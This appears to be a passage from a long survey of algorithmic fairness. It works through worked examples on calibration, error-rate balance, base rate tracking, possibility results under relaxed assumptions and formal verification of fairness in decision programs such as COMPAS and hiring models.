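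This is weak support for calibration, because the example makes each score equal to the true chance, so no arrangement of the coins could have violated it. Hedden acknowledges this and gives a separate argument. If a score of 0.6 went with different chances in the two groups, it would be different evidence about a person depending on their group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden notes that this argument may support only a weaker condition, that a given score goes with the same chance in both groups, even if that chance differs from the score.

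Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor then has to base its predictions on the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people from eight groups defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, the outcome occurs for 80% of Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, has an 80% chance of the outcome if classified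 by race or by age, 67.5% if classified by sex, and 70% if classified by all three.

Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these figures the *reference class problem*. Calibration by race does not solve it, so Emily's score may not mean the same as another person's 8. One can't demand calibration for every possible group either, because any imperfect predictor will fail for the group of people it gets wrong. The problem doesn't arise in the coin example because each person's only relevant characteristic is their coin, and the label gives the coin's true chance.

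Hu's argument weakens the main reason for thinking that calibration is necessary, but it doesn't show that miscalibration by race is harmless. Judges would still have a reason to read the same score differently for each group, as Kleinberg and colleagues described. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the degree of miscalibration by taking the difference between the groups' outcomes at each score and averaging these differences. This suits real scores better than a pass-or-fail test, since no real score is exactly calibrated.

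Other philosophers deny that calibration is necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people do not usually consider miscalibration in hiring an unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, describes a city that must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap by comparison, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely than white homeowners to have lead paint, so the score is miscalibrated, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

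A defender of calibration can reply that a 10 in this case is a decision to treat the house, not an estimate of its risk, while Hedden's claim is about predictions. The city could have kept calibrated estimates and still treated every house.

### People and coins

Rooms differ from races, and Hedden does not claim otherwise. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and the room doesn't affect which coin a person gets, whereas race affects people's schooling, income and contact with the police. The example refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups, but because of these differences, someone could still hold that fairness requires them between groups with a history of injustice. That person would need to explain why the history makes the predictor unfair, and not only the society that produced the data.

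Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point out a different contrast between people and coins. One can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release a defendant a thousand times, so a tool like COMPAS relies on what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues consider this wrong unless something justifies it, because people have a right to be treated as individuals. They imagine a car insurer that could use either of two algorithms. One sets a customer's premium using only that customer's driving record. The other also uses data about other people, so the customer may pay more because people of the same age drive badly.

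The benefits of prediction can justify using other people's data, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is shared proportionately between groups. Equal error rates might then be necessary for predictions about people, even though they are unnecessary for predictions about coins. Viganò and colleagues argue that the coin example cannot rule out this possibility, but they do not claim to have proved that equal error rates are necessary for people.

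Fleisher responds by changing the example so that a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and each coin's label is based on tosses of other coins from its batch. The predictions still seem fair. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because Viganò and colleagues say that the difference between the two kinds of data doesn't matter morally for coins.

Hedden's article contains a better answer. If defendants are sent to the two rooms at random and a calibrated algorithm predicts rearrest, error rates can still differ between the rooms. The algorithm may well base defendants' scores on what other people did, but nobody's score depends on their room, so it would be odd to demand equal error rates between the rooms. If proportionate harm matters between races but not between rooms, the explanation has to be something about race, and the objection then depends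 on social history after all.

The right to be treated as an individual is also controversial. Viganò and colleagues mention the philosopher Frederick Schauer's objection that even individual evidence depends on generalizations. They reply that a generalization from a person's own past still differs from one about other people.

### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva, a philosopher at Duke University, has proposed base rate tracking as a necessary condition of fairness. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) motivates it with the principle that any difference in treatment needs a proportionate difference in the relevant traits or behaviour.

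The coin predictor meets this condition because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. It would also meet the condition with any other set of coins, since Stewart and colleagues show that every calibrated score tracks base rates. One therefore can't use the coin example to defend calibration against Eva's proposal.

Base rate tracking does rule out some scores that sameness of meaning allows. Suppose 80% of a bank's Black applicants and 20% of its white applicants live in a poor district, where 30% of borrowers of either race default. The others live in a richer district, where 20% default. The bank gives everyone in the poor district a risk score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. Borrowers with the same score default at the same rate regardless of race, as sameness of meaning requires. But the average scores are 0.74 for Black applicants and 0.26 for white applicants,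 a gap of 48 points, while the default rates are 28% and 22%, a gap of only 6 points.

The bank's scores would also violate strict calibration, because only 30% of the people with a score of 0.9 default. If the bank used scores of 0.3 and 0.2, it would pass both tests, even if it chose to score people by district to disadvantage Black applicants. Neither condition is sufficient for fairness, and Hedden and Eva don't claim otherwise.

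*Reevaluating COMPAS* measures COMPAS against base rate tracking in four ways and finds that it deviates. COMPAS scores are not themselves probabilities, so the size of the deviation presumably depends on how one converts them to probabilities.

### A violated criterion as evidence

Fleisher thinks that violating a fairness criterion can be evidence of unfairness without being necessary or sufficient for it, and compares violations to fingerprints on a murder weapon. The murderer may have worn gloves, and an innocent person may have touched the weapon, but a detective should still look for prints. Hedden accepts that violating any of the ten criteria may be some evidence of unfairness, for instance because the violation may result from the algorithm using group membership or a proxy for it.

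Violating a criterion is stronger evidence of unfairness when fair systems rarely violate it. Suppose an auditor believes that one in five risk tools is biased, and that 90% of biased tools have a large gap in error rates. If 10% of unbiased tools also have such a gap, finding one raises the probability of bias from 20% to 69%. If 60% of unbiased tools have one, the probability rises only to 27%. Unbiased tools will often have large gaps where base rates differ a lot, as Chouldechova's theorem and the theorem about calibrated scores suggest.

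*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, similarly treats one of the ten criteria as evidence. If the ratio of false positive to false negative rates differs between groups, the system may treat the same kind of mistake as more serious for one group than for the other. This evidence would be misleading in Hedden's example, where the ratios are 3 and 1 although the predictor uses the same cutoff in both rooms.

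Fleisher thinks the unequal false positive rates of COMPAS are strong evidence of unfairness and outweigh the evidence from its calibration. Fleisher also thinks the difference in rearrest rates is itself a product of injustice. But Fleisher is assessing the surrounding social system as well as the algorithm, while Hedden asks only about the predictor. A gap in error rates could be good evidence that the criminal justice system treats Black people unfairly but poor evidence that the software does.

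### What changes for an auditor

An auditor who accepts Hedden's argument can't conclude from unequal error rates alone that a tool is unfair. The auditor would next check whether the score is calibrated in each group and whether the same cutoff applies to everyone. If so, the distribution of scores fully explains the gap in expected error rates. In room A, for example, 12 people have a score of 0.75, so the auditor should expect three false positives. The auditor would still need to find out why the groups' scores are distributed differently.

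Statistics alone can't answer that. Suppose room B instead contains ten two-headed coins and ten two-tailed coins. A company examines every coin in room A, but in room B it relies on a cheap questionnaire that is right 60% of the time. The company gives a score of 0.6 to ten people in room B, six of whom have two-headed coins, and a score of 0.4 to the other ten, four of whom have two-headed coins. Every number in the table is the same as before, and the scores are still calibrated. But people in room B now have a reasonable complaint, because the company could have looked at their coins too. To discover this, an auditor has to find out what information the company collected about each group.

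If the auditor finds a fault, equalizing the error rates may not fix it. A county could equalize the false positive rates of COMPAS by raising white defendants' scores, which would not help any Black defendants. Fleisher calls this kind of change "news management" because it removes the evidence of a problem but leaves the problem in place. Passing every criterion the auditor checks would not show that the tool is fair either, because Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can rule out further differences between the groups.

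The argument also leaves open what a court should do with a fair prediction. COMPAS's higher false positive rate for Black defendants matters to the people a judge detains, whether or not the software itself is unfair. Hedden would generally prefer to address such harms outside the predictor, for example through criminal justice reform or different cutoffs for different groups. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour and cuts income tax for low earners, instead of exempting them from the charge. But a tool's designers often can't change the law or control how courts use the scores. Where nobody can prevent the harm another way, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or stop using even a fair predictor.

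## Proofs that the criteria can be reconciled under other assumptions

Chouldechova's theorem and the one by Kleinberg and colleagues are sound, so avoiding their conclusions requires changing an assumption. Both theorems require the criteria to hold exactly, apply all of them to a single output, and take each group's base rate as fixed. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions and shown that error-rate balance can then coexist with predictive parity or calibration, although every approach still leaves someone worse off.

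### Criteria that hold approximately

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who build these systems rarely need exact equality. It suggests that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be good enough for some uses.

ProPublica's counts for Broward County show what a tolerance of five percentage points would allow. If the flags for white defendants stayed the same, a new rule for Black defendants could flag 899 of the 1,901 who were arrested again and 506 of the 1,795 who were not.

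| | White defendants | Black defendants, COMPAS | Black defendants, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 28% | 53% |
| PPV | 59% | 63% | 64% |

Under the new rule, all three gaps between the groups are just under five points, although the base rates are still far apart. The rule wrongly flags 299 fewer Black defendants, but it fails to flag 470 more who are arrested again.

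Bell and colleagues used a computer to list the combinations of error rates and PPVs, in whole percentages, that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. Across all the base rates they tried, they found 3,640 combinations with exact equality and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. For a given gap in base rates, they found more combinations when the base rates were near 50%, because the identity depends on odds. The odds differ by a factor of 1.5 for base rates of 50% and 40%, but by a factor of 2.25 for base rates of 20% and 10%.

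They also derive a formula for a version of the problem that uses overall accuracy instead of PPV. If the base rates differ by Δ and each measure may differ by up to γ, all three measures can be close enough whenever

|FNR − FPR| ≤ 2γ/Δ

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, 75% of all possible pairs of error rates qualify. Bell and colleagues present this as a relaxed impossibility theorem, but the three measures (false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy) can be equal across groups even with no tolerance. For example, a rule with both error rates at 25% classifies 75% of the people in any group correctly, whatever the group's base rate.

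The experiments used five datasets, on Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and respondents to an American census survey. A program looked for a list of people to select, 30% of whom had to be mistakes. Each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, the program found a suitable list of at least one length in 29 cases, and of every length in 15. One of the three failures was a German exam on which the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

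The experiment is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program had access to everyone's outcome when it chose the list. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable list exists, so does a model that would select it, because a model could memorize who is on the list. But such a model would be useless for next year's students. The experiment shows which tables of counts are possible, but not which of them anyone could reach by prediction.

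The test is also easier to pass on false negatives when the list is short. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a college for 100 scholarships, and 400 applicants from group A and 200 from group B would succeed. The college gives 40 scholarships to group A and 60 to group B, and 70% of the recipients in each group succeed. The false positive rates are 2% and 2.25%, and the false negative rates are 93% and 79%, so every ratio passes. Yet an applicant who would succeed has a 21% chance of a scholarship in group B, three times the 7% chance in group A. Bell and colleagues found that shorter lists often made the criteria easier to satisfy, and this effect is probably part of the reason.

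Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the earlier experiment assumed a classifier could label people in any way. They instead start from an existing score and work out which pairs of error rates each group can achieve with different cutoffs or a random choice between cutoffs. Then they look for the pairs that produce the fewest mistakes while keeping every criterion within its tolerance. Predictive parity complicates the search because PPV is a ratio, so they fix a target PPV, require each group to come close to it, and repeat the search for many targets. On the COMPAS data and on census data about income, their classifiers approximately satisfied statistical parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity together, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

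So with base rates like Broward County's, a modest tolerance makes the theorem much less restrictive. The county would have to use different cutoffs for different races and decide some cases by lottery. It would also have to defend the tolerance, which is a normative premise. Bell and colleagues recommend settling it in advance with stakeholders and experts in the subject.

### Calibrated scores and balanced decisions

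*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar of MIT, keeps both criteria exact but applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the flags.

In their model, a decision-maker sees the score and tries to minimize the harm from mistakes. If a wrong flag does k times as much harm as a missed case, the best policy is to flag everyone whose chance of a positive outcome is at least k/(k + 1). A court that considers the two mistakes equally serious would use a cutoff of 50%. Because the scores are calibrated, the court has no reason to use a different cutoff for each group.

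The proof depends on identifying which sets of flags could come from a calibrated score and a cutoff t. In each group, at least a share t of the flagged people must have a positive outcome, and less than a share t of the unflagged people must have one. These conditions are necessary because flagged people all score at least t, unflagged people all score below t, and under a calibrated score the average score of either set equals its share of positives. The conditions are also sufficient. If all the flagged people in a group receive a single score equal to their share of positives, and the unflagged people receive one equal to theirs, the scores are calibrated and the cutoff t separates the two sets.

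Now add equal error rates. Let T be the share of positives whom the rule flags in each group and F the share of negatives. The conditions become:

- T/F ≥ [t/(1 − t)] ÷ (the odds in the group with the lower base rate)
- (1 − F)/(1 − T) > (the odds in the group with the higher base rate) ÷ [t/(1 − t)]

The first makes flags reliable enough in the group where positives are rarer, and the second makes the absence of a flag reliable enough in the group where positives are more common.

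The invented county from the first section can meet both conditions. Making it eleven times as large keeps the counts in whole numbers. In group A, the county flags a random 8 out of every 11 people with a score of 0.75. In group B, it flags everyone with a score of 0.75 and a random 1 out of every 11 people with a score of 0.25.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 240 | 180 |
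| Flagged, not rearrested | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 200 | 150 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 360 | 450 |
| Total | 880 | 880 |

In both groups, the false positive rate is now 18% and the false negative rate is 45%. The new scores are 0.75 and 0.36 in group A, and 0.64 and 0.25 in group B. They are calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.5 produces these flags.

A stricter court, with a cutoff of 70%, could meet both criteria only by flagging nobody. The first condition would require T to be at least 3.9 times F, but the largest ratio that this county's information allows in both groups at once is 3. More informative data would help, and Reich and Vijaykumar stress that removing features makes the criteria harder to reconcile.

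The balanced flags have several drawbacks. Mistakes rise from 440 to 530 among the 1,760 defendants. Predictive parity fails, because 75% of flagged people in group A are rearrested and only 64% in group B. The scores also remain unbalanced, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved they must. Among people who were not rearrested, the gap between the groups' average scores grows from 0.075 to about 0.11. A judge who looked at the scores instead of the flags would see this gap.

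The common cutoff also hides a difference in treatment. A defendant whose original score was 0.75 is certain to be flagged in group B but has a 73% chance of being flagged in group A. The county now uses group membership to compute the score instead of to set the cutoff. Someone who objects to separate cutoffs for equally risky defendants has the same reason to object to this.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to ProPublica's COMPAS data and eliminated the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tried a milder version, which equalizes only the approval rates of people who would pay, on survey data about whether American adults kept up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills. In that example, a hypothetical lender considers a bad loan ten times as costly as turning down a good one.

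| | More educated payers approved | Less educated payers approved | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score, equal approval of payers | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Score without sensitive features | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

The lender's loss rises by about 3%, and reliable applicants with more education lose nearly seven percentage points. Both groups still do better than under the common practice of leaving out sensitive features.

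Pleiss and colleagues stay closer to the original theorem. They keep calibration but equalize only one error rate between groups, measured by average scores, or one weighted sum of the two error rates. They do this by withholding information at random. Adding a second, different requirement of this kind makes the criteria impossible to satisfy together again.

Their tests show that meeting even one requirement can do harm or be impossible. On income data, equalizing the average error for men and women with high incomes widened the gap between men and women with low incomes. On heart disease data, the method did little harm when the researchers counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. On the COMPAS data, the requirement could not be met, because matching the average score of Black defendants who were not rearrested would have required scores for white defendants that were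 worse than giving every white defendant the base rate.

Reich and Vijaykumar reconciled the criteria on the same COMPAS data because they count flags at one cutoff, while Pleiss and colleagues average the scores. The choice between these measures should depend on how officials use the tool. If a flag alone decides who is detained, balanced flags are what matter to defendants. If judges see the score and adjust their decisions to its size, balanced flags offer little protection. Both methods make the scores of some randomly chosen people less informative.

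### Base rates that respond to the rule

People often behave differently when they know how a system will judge them, and research on *strategic classification* studies this response. Much of it is about gaming, in which people change their recorded features but not the outcome, for instance by paying for test coaching. Gaming does not change the base rates, so the impossibility theorems still apply.

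Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study people who change the outcome itself. If a rule can change how many people in each group comply with the law, it might make the base rates equal, which is one of the exceptions in the original theorems. Penn and Patty credit earlier researchers with this observation and add a method that works even when the groups differ permanently in how hard it is to comply and how well the data reveal compliance.

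In the model, each person decides whether to comply, at a private cost c that may be negative for people who would rather comply anyway. An institution then sees a noisy signal of what the person did and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. The *stakes*, r, are the difference to the person between the two decisions. Let T be the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies and F the chance for someone who does not. Complying raises a person's expected payoff by r(T − F), so the person complies if

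c ≤ r × (T − F)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below this limit, so an institution can change the base rate by changing the stakes.

A hypothetical tax office checks small businesses in two groups and fines those it judges non-compliant. The stakes are the size of the fine. The office's check clears 90% of compliant businesses and 10% of non-compliant ones in group X. In group Y, where records are poorer, it clears 70% and 30% respectively.

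To equalize the error rates, the office makes its decisions about group X less accurate. It clears a random 75% of the group's businesses that pass the check and a random 25% of those that fail. Compliant businesses in group X now have a 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% chance of being cleared, and non-compliant ones have a 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% chance. Group Y has the same rates, so T − F is 0.4 in both groups.

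**Equalizing behaviour.** Suppose compliance costs follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of $1,000 in group X and $2,000 in group Y, and a standard deviation of $1,000 in both. A fine of $2,500 makes compliance worthwhile for businesses whose costs are below 0.4 × $2,500 = $1,000, which is half of group X but only 16% of group Y. If the office doubles the fine for group Y, the limit for that group rises to $2,000, and half of its businesses comply too.

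| | Group X | Group Y, same fine | Group Y, doubled fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Businesses that comply | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| Cleared businesses that comply | 70% | 31% | 70% |

With the doubled fine, both groups have the same base rate and error rates, so every other measure based on decisions and outcomes is also equal. Penn and Patty prove that some combination of randomization and stakes always achieves this equality in their model.

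### Equal stakes and aligned incentives

The office has now made the stakes of the same decision twice as high for one group as for the other. Penn and Patty therefore add two criteria. *Equal stakes* requires r to be the same for both groups. *Aligned incentives* requires that the rule not push compliance in any group below the level it would have if the decision had no consequences.

Error-rate balance, predictive parity and both new criteria can hold together if and only if, for some cost of zero or more, the same share of each group has compliance costs at or below it. No such cost exists in the example, because at every cost level a smaller share of group Y can comply. Imposing the same fine on both groups therefore always produces less compliance in group Y.

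The result changes if costs average zero in group X and $1,000 in group Y, with standard deviations of $2,000 and $1,000. In each group, 84% of people then have costs below $2,000. A fine of $5,000 for everyone makes compliance worthwhile for exactly these people, and all four criteria hold. If the costs changed slightly, there would still be a level below which the two groups had equal shares, though it would no longer be $2,000. Penn and Patty are therefore right that such cases are not mere coincidences.

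If group Y's costs instead averaged −$1,000, the groups' compliance rates would match only at a cost of −$2,000. To reach that point with equal stakes, the office would have to penalize businesses for appearing compliant. Compliance would fall to 16% in both groups, from 50% in one and 84% in the other with no fines. Although nobody would want this outcome, it would satisfy error-rate balance, predictive parity and equal stakes.

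Aligned incentives is a weak safeguard because it compares compliance with what it would be without consequences, not with what it is now. The construction in Penn and Patty's proof sets the stakes at zero for the group that is more compliant to begin with. In the tax office example, it would abolish the fine for group X and keep group Y's at $2,500. Compliance in group X would drop from 50% to 16%, matching group Y, and the rule would pass. Penn and Patty offer the construction as an existence proof, not as advice, and note that higher stakes for both groups would also work.

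### Unequal penalties for the same decision

The doubled fine is hardest to defend to compliant businesses. The office wrongly fines 30% of them in both groups, so a compliant business's expected loss is $750 in group X and $1,500 in group Y. Error-rate balance is meant to protect them, but here it equalizes the rate of wrongful fines while the expected loss in group Y is twice as large. The randomization also harms group X by raising the share of its compliant businesses that are wrongly fined from 10% to 30%.

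Penn and Patty do not say whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy. They cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 decision in which the US Supreme Court required employers to justify neutral rules that disproportionately exclude a group, and they read it as accepting that unequal treatment may be a warranted remedy. The opinion doesn't support this reading, since the Court wrote that Congress had prohibited preference for any group, minority or majority. An American agency that set different fines for different races would face strict scrutiny, as would a court that set different detention thresholds for them. A judge would be very unlikely to accept a double fine for one race because its members find the law harder to obey.

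Groups defined by income or the size of a business raise fewer legal problems. Penn and Patty mention income-scaled penalties as a familiar case of different consequences for the same decision. But these penalties aim to be equally painful for everyone, and a rich person pays a larger fine because a small one would hardly matter to them. Since r in the model measures what the decision is worth to the person, income-scaled fines are closer to equal stakes than to unequal ones.

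The office could instead keep the fine at $2,500 for everyone and pay a $2,500 bonus to each business in group Y that it clears. A cleared business in group Y would again end up $5,000 better off than a fined one, so businesses would respond in the same way, but compliant businesses in group Y would gain $1,000 on average instead of losing $1,500. Many people who would reject the double fine might accept this, although businesses in group X would have reason to complain that they get no bonus, and a bonus that depended on race would face the same legal test.

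None of this helps a court using a tool like COMPAS, because the model assumes that people act before the decision, knowing it will follow, while a pretrial score predicts what a defendant will do after it. Penn and Patty restrict their argument to settings such as taxes, regulation and benefits, and exclude criminal history and medical diagnoses, which no incentive can change.

Where the model does fit, an institution could try to lower the cost of complying instead. If free bookkeeping help reduced costs by $1,000 for every business in group Y, the two groups would have the same costs, and a single fine of $2,500 would satisfy all four criteria. Penn and Patty consider this harder than changing a penalty, because an institution may be unable to observe or reduce people's costs. If the office offered the help to struggling businesses in both groups, it would avoid treating the groups differently,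 but compliance would rise in group X too and some of the gap might remain.

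## Proving that one particular program is fair

The theorems so far are about whole classes of rules. A company that already uses a hiring program may want to know something narrower, whether that program meets a given criterion. Computer scientists call proving this kind of claim *program verification*, and they more often use it to check for faults such as division by zero. The proof covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried.

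Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, applied the idea to fairness. Their verifier needs three things:

- the code of the decision program
- a *population model*, which is a second program that generates random applicants
- a fairness condition, such as a minimum ratio between two groups' hiring rates

The verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for that population, or that it fails. Most audits instead measure fairness on a dataset, which may not represent the people the program will be used on. The population model is a modelling assumption, and it may not represent them either.

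### A hiring program

The example program takes as input the rank of an applicant's college and the applicant's years of experience, but not the applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience exceed the college's rank minus five. Someone from the 12th-ranked college therefore needs more than seven years.

In the population model, college ranks follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and experience follows one with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5. About 16% of applicants belong to a protected minority. The model adds five to the rank of their colleges, so they tend to come from lower-ranked ones. The fairness condition is

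Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | not minority) > 0.9

It resembles the four-fifths rule, a guideline for American employers that uses 0.8.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, present a tool called FairSquare that settles such questions automatically. It first rewrites the ratio without conditional probabilities:

[Pr(hired and minority) × Pr(not minority)] / [Pr(hired and not minority) × Pr(minority)]

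Each applicant is a point in a three-dimensional space of ethnicity, college rank and experience. The hired applicants from outside the minority fill a region with a slanted edge, which makes its probability hard to calculate. The probability of a box is easier to calculate, because it is the product of the probabilities of its three sides. The program hires everyone outside the minority who has a college rank of 15 or better and more than ten years of experience. These applicants form a box inside the region, so the region's probability is at least 84% × 16% × 50%, or 6.7%. A second box, with ranks from 15 to 20 and more than 15 years of experience, raises this minimum by 2 percentage points.

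Each new box that doesn't overlap the others raises this lower bound. FairSquare also fills the space outside the region with boxes. If those contain at least 80% of applicants, the region contains at most 20%. FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

Suppose the boxes show that hired minority applicants are between 1.3% and 1.6% of all applicants, and other hired applicants between 14% and 17%. The ratio is then between 0.4 and 0.6. The upper bound is below 0.9, which proves the program unfair even if the exact ratio (about 0.48) is unknown. An outside party can check the proof by recalculating the boxes. If the true ratio were exactly 0.9, the bounds would keep getting closer to it and the tool would never return an answer.

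Albarghouthi and colleagues then repair the program by multiplying years of experience by five before the comparison with college rank. FairSquare proves that the new program meets the condition, and its ratio is about 0.95. But the repair doesn't change the bar for hiring, so the share of applicants hired rises from 17% to 86%. Two groups' hiring rates can't be far apart when a program hires nearly everyone. If the company raised the bar until it hired 17% again, the ratio would be about 0.71 and the repaired program would fail, so the proof is of little use to a company with a fixed number of jobs.

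### What the verifiers have checked

To test FairSquare, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small programs on American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and imagined an employer using them to set salaries. The largest decision tree had 44 conditional steps, and the largest neural network had three inputs and two hidden units. They also made versions of two of these programs that were adjusted to favour women. They counted a program as fair if a woman's chance of the high salary was more than 85% of a man's. They checked all 13 programs against three population models, with a limit of 15 minutes for the main calculation.

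| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features unrelated to each other | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Features correlated | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Features correlated, with one added constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If sex is unrelated to every other feature, a program that does not use sex is fair. FairSquare proved six programs fair for that unrealistic population and unfair for a second one, in which sex is related to other features. Several of the unfair programs were decision trees that did not use sex.

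The two adjusted programs passed for all three populations. One changed 15% of women's low-salary decisions to high ones, which lowered its accuracy on the training data from 79% to 76%. A woman and a man with identical records then had different chances of the high salary, and defenders of a single threshold object to this difference.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) gave up certainty to check larger programs. Their tool, VeriFair, doesn't need access to the program's code. It draws random people from the population model, runs the program on them and compares the groups' results. It keeps sampling until the chance of a wrong verdict falls below a chosen limit, which can be as low as one in ten billion.

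Bastani and colleagues tried VeriFair on a neural network with about 16 million parameters that recognizes sketches of dogs. The largest network tested with FairSquare had 37 parameters. To count as fair, the sketch network had to recognize dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair took about ten minutes to show that the network failed, with a ratio of about 0.59. When they set the required ratio at 0.59, VeriFair had not produced a result after 96 hours.

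The one-in-ten-billion figure accounts only for random sampling error. The sketches came from two other neural networks, one trained to imitate American drawings and the other foreign ones. If the second network's imitations were less accurate, that could explain part of the gap, and more sampling would not reveal this.

Work on larger networks has continued. *NNV3* (2026) extends a neural network verifier to new types of network and cites FairNNV, a version of the tool meant for certifying fairness. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) aims to build a guarantee of individual fairness into a network's training, so that no one has to look for a proof afterwards.

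A guarantee about individuals differs from FairSquare's. One example is that the decision about a person would stay the same if their recorded sex were different. Any program that never reads sex, including the decision trees that gave women the high salary too rarely, would pass this test for every person.

### Writing the definitions down

Before anyone can verify a program, someone has to state the fairness condition in a formal language. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, offer a general template for such statements. A scenario consists of agents, resources and their attributes, such as how much each agent needs. An outcome lists who receives what, and a fairness measure gives each outcome a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair). If r(a) is the total value that agent a receives and q(a) is what a needs, three of the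 measures are:

- *equality*: r(a) = r(b) for every two agents a and b
- *equity*: r(a) ≥ q(a) for every agent
- *strict equity*: r(a) = q(a) for every agent

The proofs show that strict equity implies equity, that software pipelines for equality and equity compute what the definitions require, and that equality can be rewritten as strict equity. In the last proof, everyone's needs are defined as exactly what one arbitrarily chosen agent received. This is valid, but the needs are set after the outcome is known, so the proof doesn't show that equal shares meet anyone's actual needs.

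Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, add a case from Australia's child care subsidy. Dividing the budget equally gives about 1,275 Australian dollars a month to each family, or 896 for each child. Both divisions are equal, so a government using the formal language has to specify which one it means. For strict equity, they calculate each family's need from the government's own payment scale. Payments that follow the scale therefore satisfy strict equity by definition, whether or not a family can afford child care.

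Both papers make a mistake in their measure for detecting the kind of bias that ProPublica reported in COMPAS. The measure is the size of the correlation between being wrongly flagged and belonging to the protected group. If a tool wrongly flagged everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the measure would be 1, which in this language means perfectly fair. The correlation should be subtracted from 1, as the Gini index is in both papers.

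The other mistake is the 2026 paper's proposition that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in their protected attribute. Suppose four people with identical finances want a loan, two from each of two groups, and the bank lends to one person in each group. The groups have equal approval rates, but the person refused in one group envies the borrower in the other. The published proof assumes that group fairness entitles a particular person to a loan, when it constrains only each group's approval rate.

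### Proofs that a computer has checked

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof. Lean would have rejected the proposition about envy, but it would have accepted the upside-down measure, because it doesn't check whether a definition is well chosen. Programmers can use Lean to verify code in the language Mendez and Kampik's software is written in, but the propositions in their papers have ordinary written proofs.

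Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof of Chouldechova's theorem or of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The existing proofs are each a few lines of algebra, so a careful reader can already check them. A proof assistant such as Lean would be more useful for a proof like Friedler and colleagues' argument about yes-or-no decisions, which depends on the false claim that no two applicants get the same decision.

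Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a joint decision, have used a proof assistant to check an impossibility theorem of their own. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) describes a proof that began as the output of an SMT solver. The researchers turned it into about 400 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle to remove any doubt that it was correct.

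The nearest equivalent in algorithmic fairness is *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has 305 theorems and lemmas checked in Lean. It shows that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance to a model's predictions can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. One part of the Lean code applies this result to audits that look for proxies, such as a postcode standing in for race, and compares them to a coin flip.

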